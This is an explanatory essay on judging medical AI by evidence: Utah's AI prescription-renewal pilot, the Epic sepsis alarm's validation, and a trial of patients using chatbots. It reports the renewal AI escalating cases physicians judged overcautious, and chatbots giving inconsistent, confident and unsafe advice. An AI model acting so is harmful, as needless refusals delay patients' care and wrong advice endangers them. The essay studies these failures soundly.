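Four disagreements in 500 cases is a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2%, which is precise enough for most purposes. Ten times as many cases at the same rate would narrow the interval to about 0.6% to 1.1%, but the state would learn little more about renewals.

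The weak step is extrapolating from the urgent care study to prescription renewals. Just over half of the patients in the study had at least two chronic conditions, but most had sought care for something else. The most common diagnoses were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. High blood pressure was the main diagnosis in only 9 of the 500 consultations. Diabetes and high cholesterol are not on the study's list of main diagnoses that occurred more than once, although the pilot covers many drugs for both.

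The two tasks require different judgments, so a better mix of patients would not have fixed this. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it now. Someone renewing a prescription usually knows the diagnosis already and has to find out whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe or useless. A system could be very good at recognising sinusitis and still renew a diabetes drug that has become unsafe because the patient's kidneys have begun to fail.

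The state made much the same distinction. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the pilot, considered whether the AI should have to consult each patient's full medical record. Doctors in emergency departments and urgent care often prescribe without one, a possible reason not to require it. The Office concluded that those settings are "not interchangeable" with chronic renewals, because emergency doctors can examine the patient and urgent-care clinicians can at least observe the patient and ask follow-up questions. Chronic care depends on how kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed over months, and the Office accepted that neither a prescription record nor a single AI chat reliably captures this.

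The Office was discussing access to records and did not mention the 99.2%, but its reasoning also applies to that score. The study tested the AI in a setting where long-term information matters less, while the pilot uses it where the Office says this information matters most.

### What 250 reviewed patients can show

The missing evidence would have to come from the pilot. Doctronic acknowledged this in its proposal, which described the pilot as a way to validate the AI on renewals. The proposal is Schedule B of the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 although its title calls it a draft. The contract sets out three phases.

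| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

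Schedule B sets the sample sizes but no pass marks. For example, it lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but doesn't specify whether 85% or 99% would be enough to move on. The state has said only that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the next phase. This is a serious gap, because anyone who wants the pilot to continue can find a reason to call the results good enough after seeing them.

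The sample sizes can at least be checked against what they are able to detect. Suppose the 250 patients in phase one produce no dangerous renewals at all. If the true failure rate is $p$ and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

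$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. For 250 cases the upper limit is 1.2%, so a perfect phase one could not rule out a rate of one dangerous renewal in about 83. A perfect phase two, with 1,000 patients, would lower the limit to 0.3%.

Rare harms can easily go undetected in both phases. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of seeing none would be 78% in 250 cases and 29% in all 1,250.

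The limit also applies only to the mix of drugs that the patients take. The contract lists 192 drugs, so many of them may come up once or never in phase one. If 20 of the 250 patients took a blood thinner (an invented number) and none of their renewals went wrong, the failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 14%. The signed contract specifies the first 250 patients altogether, but Becker's describes a much stronger design, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Under that design, each class would have its own limit of 1.2%.

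These calculations assume that later patients resemble the early ones. The Office says it cannot take this for granted because it does not know what kind of people choose to use the service. The calculations also assume that the system stays the same, but Schedule B includes a promise to improve the AI continuously, including by training it on clinical outcomes. The version in phase three may therefore not be the one that physicians checked in phase one.

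Phase three is unlikely to catch errors that the earlier phases miss, at least quickly. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals in a month and five are wrong. A random sample of 5–10% would contain, on average, 0.25 to 0.5 errors. Physicians will also review the cases that the AI escalates, but those won't include dangerous renewals that the AI failed to recognise.

### The medical board's objection

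On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Their clinical objection, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, was that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", including checks for side effects and new drug interactions. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a renewal. A clinician then has to judge whether the drug is causing it.

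The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day to suspend the pilot. It replied that the AI must make its own comprehensive assessment, covering side effects and interactions, and escalate complex cases. But its main reason was that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

That is a good answer to a demand for immediate suspension, but it only covers phase one. If physicians catch the AI's mistakes before they reach a pharmacy, patients can be safe even when the AI is not. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the AI and physician together, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen once the physician steps back. More useful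 evidence on the same page comes from Doctronic's analysis of the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, which put the risk in each no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

The May memorandum gave further reasons for continuing:

- The drug list leaves out controlled substances, injectables and other medicines that the Office considered riskier.
- Patients already get renewals from people who know little about them. Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and busy clinics often approve requests with little individual review.
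- Failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and easier renewals might help.
- The pilot would produce data that nobody has yet.

The comparison with existing practice is probably the strongest of these. If the alternative is a hurried approval, or going without the drug for weeks, the AI does not need to be perfect to be an improvement. The estimate of 125,000 deaths is weaker support because it covers every reason people don't take their medicines, including many that faster renewals wouldn't address. The Office also acknowledged on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

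The argument from the drug list is also weaker than it appears. The Office claimed that the list had already excluded the drugs for which a full medical record matters most, but the list in the signed contract includes the diabetes drug metformin and cholesterol-lowering statins. Earlier in the same memorandum, the Office had given both as examples of drugs for which laboratory results are relevant.

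The Office did not require access to full records, partly because doing so might have shut out the 22.1% of adults in Utah who have no primary care provider. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and document why any patient refuses both.

It also proposed tighter rules for some drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, would come off the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about day 90, and have current lab results on file. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. These sensible changes came from the boards' objections and clinical advice, and could not have been derived from the 99.2% score.

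Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, argues that the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than quick dismissal. Renewals add unpaid work to a heavy administrative load, and many prescriptions for chronic conditions hardly change over the years. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after approval without the scrutiny the original version received.

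### The first five months

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the remaining 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

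Multiplying these percentages out gives the picture for every 100 requests:

| | Physician satisfied | Physician wanted more |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 66 | 6 |
| **AI escalated** | 9 | 19 |

The AI and the physicians therefore agreed on about 85% of all requests. The six requests in the top right matter most, because in phase three the AI would have issued those renewals without a physician seeing them first. The AI escalated about three quarters of the roughly 25 requests that physicians thought needed more attention. This share is the recall of the AI's escalations, which the headline figure of 91% does not show.

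A physician who wants a laboratory result has not necessarily found a dangerous prescription, and many of those six patients would presumably have been fine. The disagreements are still informative because the physicians asked for the kind of up-to-date information that the Office had identified as most important in chronic care, and that a study of urgent-care visits was least likely to test.

The nine overcautious escalations took extra time and caused inconvenience but are much less of a safety concern. The Office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

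Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that physicians' agreement with the AI rose from 91% to 97% after a secondary review. The state had said that disputed cases go to a further review, so the 97% appears to count a renewal as correct if either of two physicians approved it. If so, the second reviewer sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases.

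A second opinion is a reasonable way to separate real problems from one doctor's caution. But re-examining only the disagreements can only raise the score, because it misses any objections a second physician might have had to renewals the first approved. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and, like the first, approved 91% overall. If 97% of the renewals had approval from at least one of them, then $91\% + 91\% - 97\% = 85\%$ had approval from both. The score would be 97% if one approval is enough and 85% if both are necessary. For a drug with serious risks, the lower figure is arguably the better guide.

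The 97% and the earlier 99.2% are both high rates of agreement with physicians, but they measure quite different things, so the 97% doesn't confirm the 99.2%. To get the 99.2%, a language model compared two complete treatment plans, mostly for acute complaints, and allowed different drugs and doses. The 97% is based on physicians' judgments of whether to renew one particular drug. It covers only the 72% of requests that the AI had recommended for renewal, which excludes the harder cases. The gap between the two numbers therefore can't show whether the AI does better or worse on chronic care.

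They do share a weakness. The clinicians in the study had read the AI's note first, and the physicians in the pilot judged each renewal using information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the physician might not know there was a reason to disagree.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company needs good agreement figures to reach the next phase, so a check by physicians with no stake in it would be very useful. The reviewers were not necessarily biased, and they did object to one recommendation in eleven.

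TechTarget gave the percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. Phase one of the contract covers 250 patients, so if each asked for one renewal, the AI recommended at most about 180 renewals. With 180 cases, the 95% interval around 91% runs from about 86% to 94%, and it would be wider with fewer. Sampling error matters more for this score than for the 99.2%, but this score is much more relevant.

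### Attack testing and the pilot's status

An outside team tested the system with attacks and found potential weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. The answer is relevant because most patients have no reason to deceive a service that renews their blood-pressure pills. But any member of the public can use the service, so the state also needs evidence about dishonest patients, which the 91% agreement rate does not provide.

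Utah is making these judgements largely alone. The Associated Press reported in July that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to the medical board urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

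Fierce Healthcare still reported that the pilot was in phase one after the five-month results came out. In October 2026, Yesil said the state planned to reduce human review if safety thresholds held. The state has also begun an independent review of the interactions that Doctronic's physicians assessed, but no results were known by mid-October. The twelve-month contract ends on 24 October 2026 and can be extended once, by up to a year.

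## A hospital sepsis alarm and the threshold at which it acts

Doctronic's score came from a different task than the one Utah approved. Even a score from the right task can be a poor reason to deploy a system, and the Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a response to infection that damages the patient's organs. Sepsis is hard to recognise early, and early treatment saves lives.

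The developer, Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released version 1 of the model in 2018 and a redesigned version 2 in 2022. The best-known criticism of the model, from 2021, therefore concerns the older version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 using version 2.

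Both versions calculate a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, based on the patient's record. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

### The 2021 validation

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested version 1 on past records from their own hospitals. This was an external validation, a test on data not used to build the model. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, a *base rate* of about 7%.

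Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. AUC is another name for AUROC, the measure of ranking used in the RISED tests. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The team also measured the alarm's performance at the threshold their hospital used, which was within the range Epic suggested. *Sensitivity*, the medical name for recall, was 33%, so the alarm missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis who did not set it off, was 83%. With a base rate of 7%, these figures imply the following for every 1,000 hospitalisations:

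| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 23 | 158 |
| **No alarm** | 47 | 772 |

Only 23 of the 181 alarms are correct. This share, about 13%, is the *positive predictive value*. The team reported 12% because the exact base rate was closer to 6.6%. Staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case.

The *negative predictive value*, the share of patients without an alarm who had no sepsis, was 95%. But 93% of all hospitalisations were free of sepsis, so the absence of an alarm lowered the estimated probability of sepsis only from about 7% to about 5%.

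Singh explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. He did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Epic had included every case that a hospital billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Epic had trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but a hospital gains most from a warning about sepsis that its doctors have missed. Coston and colleagues would call this mismatch target misalignment.

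Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It considered Michigan's threshold fairly low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and said that a higher one would be better for ordinary doctors and nurses because it produces fewer false alarms. Epic was right that the sensitivity, specificity and predictive values depend on the threshold, but changing it could not have improved the AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Raising the threshold also could not have increased the sensitivity, which was already only 33%.

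### Why a ranking cannot justify an alarm

AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this is a problem with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The paper concludes that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

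An alarm divides patients into two groups at one threshold, and the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of version 2 shows that the AUC is a poor guide to that share. They followed 227,091 hospital encounters (emergency visits and admissions) at four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned the model on its own records. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

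| Health system | AUC | Base rate | Threshold score | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but alarms were right more often in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common. The thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and possibly far fewer.

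The same thing can happen with a single group of patients if the definition of sepsis changes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians its scores. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on the federal standard for quality reporting and 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the research definition on which they had trained the model. But at every threshold, a larger share of alarms was correct under Sepsis-3, because 2.9% of encounters met that definition and only 1.2% met the other.

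### Net benefit

Whether 158 false alarms are worth tolerating for 23 correct ones depends on what staff do when they receive an alarm. *Net benefit* is a measure that takes this into account. Let $p$ be the risk of sepsis at which a clinician would be just willing to act. A clinician who acts at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so a false alarm does one ninth as much harm as a correct alarm does good. More generally, the ratio is $p/(1-p)$. If $TP$ is the number of correct alarms, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $n$ the number of patients, then

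$$NB = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Having no alarm gives a net benefit of zero. For the 2021 alarm, the results at two values of $p$ are

$$p = 10\%: \quad 0.0231 - 0.1581 \times \tfrac{0.10}{0.90} \approx +0.005$$

$$p = 15\%: \quad 0.0231 - 0.1581 \times \tfrac{0.15}{0.85} \approx -0.005$$

At a risk threshold of 10%, the alarm is as good as finding about five cases per 1,000 hospitalisations with no false alarms. At 15%, it is worse than no alarm by about the same amount. Suppose a hospital used these as hypothetical thresholds, sending a nurse to check any patient with a 10% risk but starting strong antibiotics only at 15%. The same measured performance would support using the alarm to send the nurse and count against using it to start the antibiotics.

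An alarm improves decisions only if $p$ lies between the risk of sepsis in patients without an alarm and the risk in patients with one. In the table of 1,000 hospitalisations, these risks are about 6% and 13%. A clinician whose $p$ is above 13% has no reason to act on the alarm, and one whose $p$ is below 6% should check everyone regardless. For version 2, at the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, the upper limit ranges from 13% in Michigan to 26% in Oregon. A clinician who acts at 15% would therefore gain from the alarm at three of the four systems but not in Michigan.

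Epic's point about tuning is stronger here. A clinician who acts at a 15% chance of sepsis would sensibly choose a higher alarm threshold than Michigan's, and version 1 might have had a positive net benefit at that higher threshold. For that, more than 15% of its alarms would have had to be correct, and it would still have caught no more than a third of the cases.

A hospital needs local data to choose that threshold, because the model's scores are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. At their hospitals, 11.4% of the patients who reached a score of 9 or more had sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition.

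### Warnings that arrive after the doctor has acted

The calculation above counts every correct alarm as a full benefit, but an alarm adds little if doctors have already begun treatment. Version 1 correctly flagged about 840 patients in the Michigan study. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received timely treatment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

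If only those 183 count as benefits, there are about five useful alarms per 1,000 hospitalisations instead of 23. The net benefit at $p = 10\%$ falls to about −0.013, and the alarm helps only clinicians who would act at a risk of 3% or less. This calculation is pessimistic because a warning may also have led to earlier treatment for some of the other patients. It still suggests that timing matters at least as much as the choice between 10% and 15%.

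*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the timing of version 1's predictions. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that it fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when Kamran and colleagues kept only predictions made before treatment began.

Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' existing concern about sepsis (*University of Michigan's Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when a patient begins to show symptoms. A model that uses these orders can give a high score because the doctor is already worried, which improves its measured accuracy without giving the doctor new information.

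Epic answered that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published evidence that it helped patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Deaths are a much better basis for a deployment decision than AUC. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff looked harder for sepsis after the change and recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alert had saved nobody.

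Version 2 does considerably better on timing. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that often signals a suspicion of sepsis). The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the alarm was right, it typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the health system.

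Dutta and colleagues also found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they kept only predictions from before cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions from before the first lactate test. Version 2 may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions, though clearly less than version 1 did.

Two features of the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues could make version 2 look better than it is. Their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a missed case. The alarm was also live, so a doctor who responded to it by ordering a culture and antibiotics could turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which is some reassurance about the second. Dutta and colleagues'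 silent test avoids the second problem entirely and produced a similar AUC of 0.89.

Even a warning that precedes the formal onset of sepsis may not be early enough. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median warning in Dutta and colleagues' main analysis came only 3.4 hours before onset. The comparison is rough because clinicians may be quicker to treat in a survey than on a busy ward.

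### One patient, many alarms

Most of these figures treat a whole hospital stay as one prediction, but staff may see several alarms for the same patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts both per stay and per prediction.

The usual analysis used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, it was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alarms were right. A second analysis compared each hour's score with whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The average AUC was 0.62, and only 4% of alarms were right.

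Tuttle and colleagues explain that the usual method ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis set off earlier in their stay. It also makes the alarm look better because patients without sepsis have shorter stays, and so less time to set off a false alarm.

Hospitals often mute an alarm for several hours after it goes off, to spare the staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms were suppressing later correct ones. A hospital's choice about muting can therefore undo much of the model's value without any change to the model.

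The low AUC may not apply elsewhere. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version of the model without local training, and their study is a preprint from one health system. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour period with a locally trained version. The low share of correct alarms is better supported, because Wong and colleagues also found that only 3% to 5% of scores above their thresholds preceded sepsis within 12 hours. A nurse deciding whether to respond to a single alarm should compare $p$ with a figure in this range, not with the 13% to 26% for whole stays.

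### When clinicians disagree about the threshold

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for models that support medical decisions. They asked whether each measure is *proper*, meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected result, and whether it clearly measures either statistical performance or the value of decisions, without mixing the two. Only F1, the measure used to check the paper-sifting model at the start, failed both tests.

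They recommend reporting the AUC together with a plot of predicted against observed risk, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps these recommendations.

Net benefit requires a value for $p$, and clinicians disagree about what it should be. Van Calster and colleagues report that when clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, the thresholds they considered reasonable for advanced surgery ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using the 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, compared with 1.5 at 40%. Patients may also weigh the harms differently from their doctors.

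The usual answer is to plot net benefit across all reasonable thresholds, producing a decision curve. In the test of ADNEX on 894 women, the model had a higher net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 40% than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one. Clinicians could therefore disagree about $p$ within that range and still agree to use the model. Version 1 of the sepsis model, at Michigan's threshold, helped only when $p$ was between about 6% and 13%, so a modest disagreement about $p$ could reverse the decision. Dutta and colleagues' decision curves for version 2 also showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm.

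Hospitals cannot avoid the disagreement by using a statistical formula to set the threshold. A common method maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets $p$ equal to the base rate. At Mass General Brigham, where the base rate under Sepsis-3 was 2.9%, that would mean accepting about 33 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. That ratio might be reasonable for a quick look at the patient's chart, but hardly for a course of antibiotics.

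Net benefit also counts every false alarm as equally harmful. But staff who have answered twenty false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one, even if that patient has sepsis. A hospital can estimate this harm only by observing how its staff respond to the alarms.

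## Medical chatbots scored alone and used by patients

A hospital can watch how its nurses respond to an alarm, but the people who act on a public medical chatbot's answers are at home, often worried, and usually unobserved. Developers often justify releasing such a chatbot by citing the model's score on medical exam questions, a test that involves no patients.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial of people using chatbots for medical advice. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each chatted with one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control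 group could use whatever they normally used at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant's answer on conditions counted as correct if it named any condition on that list.

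When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and was clearly better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means a success rate of roughly 47% if a third of the chatbot users succeeded.

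The fall from 95% to about a third may overstate what was lost. Giving credit for any match favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Someone deciding whether to call an ambulance also needs to know the right level of care more than the name of the disease. The average fall in identifying the level of care was only a little over 12 points, and for Llama 3 it could have been chance. But the models already scored poorly on level of care when tested alone, so the 95% would have been a bad reason to release them as triage advisers even if every user had copied out the scenario word for word.

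### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which separates what the chatbot said from what the user concluded.

| | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model in conversation: mentioned one | User's answer: relevant conditions per answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
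| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested alone and in 69% when a person described the scenario to them. The answers those people then wrote down named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases.

To explain the first drop, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Thirty conversations are enough to identify kinds of failure but too few to measure how common they are, since the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 35% to 70%.

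The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another case, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two users described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

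The second drop happened after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Real users also leave out context and ask leading questions. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) found both in *What's Up, Doc?*, a study of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. The conversations average a little over two user messages each (about 25,000 in total), so a chatbot has few chances to ask for what is missing.

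### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

A score that is always too high can still be useful if testers know how much to subtract. Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores could be corrected this way. They used 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For several combinations of model and scenario, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so exam scores could not be used to identify the scenarios in which users would score poorly. Noise may explain some of this lack of correlation, because the number of questions per scenario ranged from six to 40.

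The researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participant, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. This should be a better test than scoring the models alone, since it requires a conversation. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of 300 conversations, almost the same as the models' score alone. They named a relevant condition in 60.7%, far more often than real people did.

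The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas real people varied. When the simulated success rate on a scenario was ten points higher, the real rate was only two to three points higher for level of care, and no higher for conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios, but even the upper ends of their intervals are well below the ten points we would see if simulated patients perfectly matched real ones.

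The trial tested only one simulator with one set of instructions, so a better simulator may exist. A developer would still have to compare it with real people before relying on it.

### What newer models might change

Participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones. The 34.5% therefore doesn't estimate how well people would do with a chatbot in late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. Llama 3 already named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases when it worked alone, so more medical knowledge could hardly have raised that score. For users to do better, the chatbot would have to ask better questions and explain its answers more clearly, which newer models may well do.

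*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a study with no human participants, concludes that a test's format affects how often consumer health AI appears to fail at triage. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), clinical language models lost accuracy when another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, retold exam questions in patients' voices. Experiments like these can measure how a patient's wording affects a model's answers, but not what patients do with those answers.

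### Whether the weaknesses of a test multiply

Testers increasingly use language models in several roles at once. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), for example, GPT-5.2 ran an emergency triage tool, played the patient and judged the result, although clinical raters also assessed 40 cases. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a way to estimate how much such a score is worth:

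$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3.$$

$V_1$ is how closely the test tasks match the intended ones. $V_2$ is how well results with simulated users agree with results from real users, and $V_3$ is how well the judge agrees with an independent reference, normally human raters. Each term has a maximum of 1. Caban's worked example is

$$0.70 \times 0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.39.$$

The total is about 0.30 if the judge's term drops to 0.58 because one company's models fill every role and the testers chose an unsuitable measure of agreement. These values are illustrative. Caban advises validating a score independently before using it for consequential deployment decisions if its total is 0.50 or less, and redesigning the test if the total is 0.30 or less.

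Caban calls the formula a conceptual model and offers no proof. Multiplying is correct if a problem at one stage makes a problem at another no more or less likely. In that case, if 70% of test cases come through the first stage undistorted and 75% come through each of the other two, 39% come through all three. But if the problems fall on the same cases, perhaps because every stage does badly with patients who write in dialect, as many as 70% could come through. If they fall on different cases, it could be as few as 20%.

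So the product is not a reliable upper limit. Models with the same weaknesses may fail on the same cases, which would push the true validity above the product. Caban argues that the product remains an upper limit even when a single company's models fill every role, and that the true validity may be lower still because estimates taken from other tests will be too optimistic. The concern about optimistic estimates is reasonable, but finding out which effect is larger requires testing the particular combination of models.

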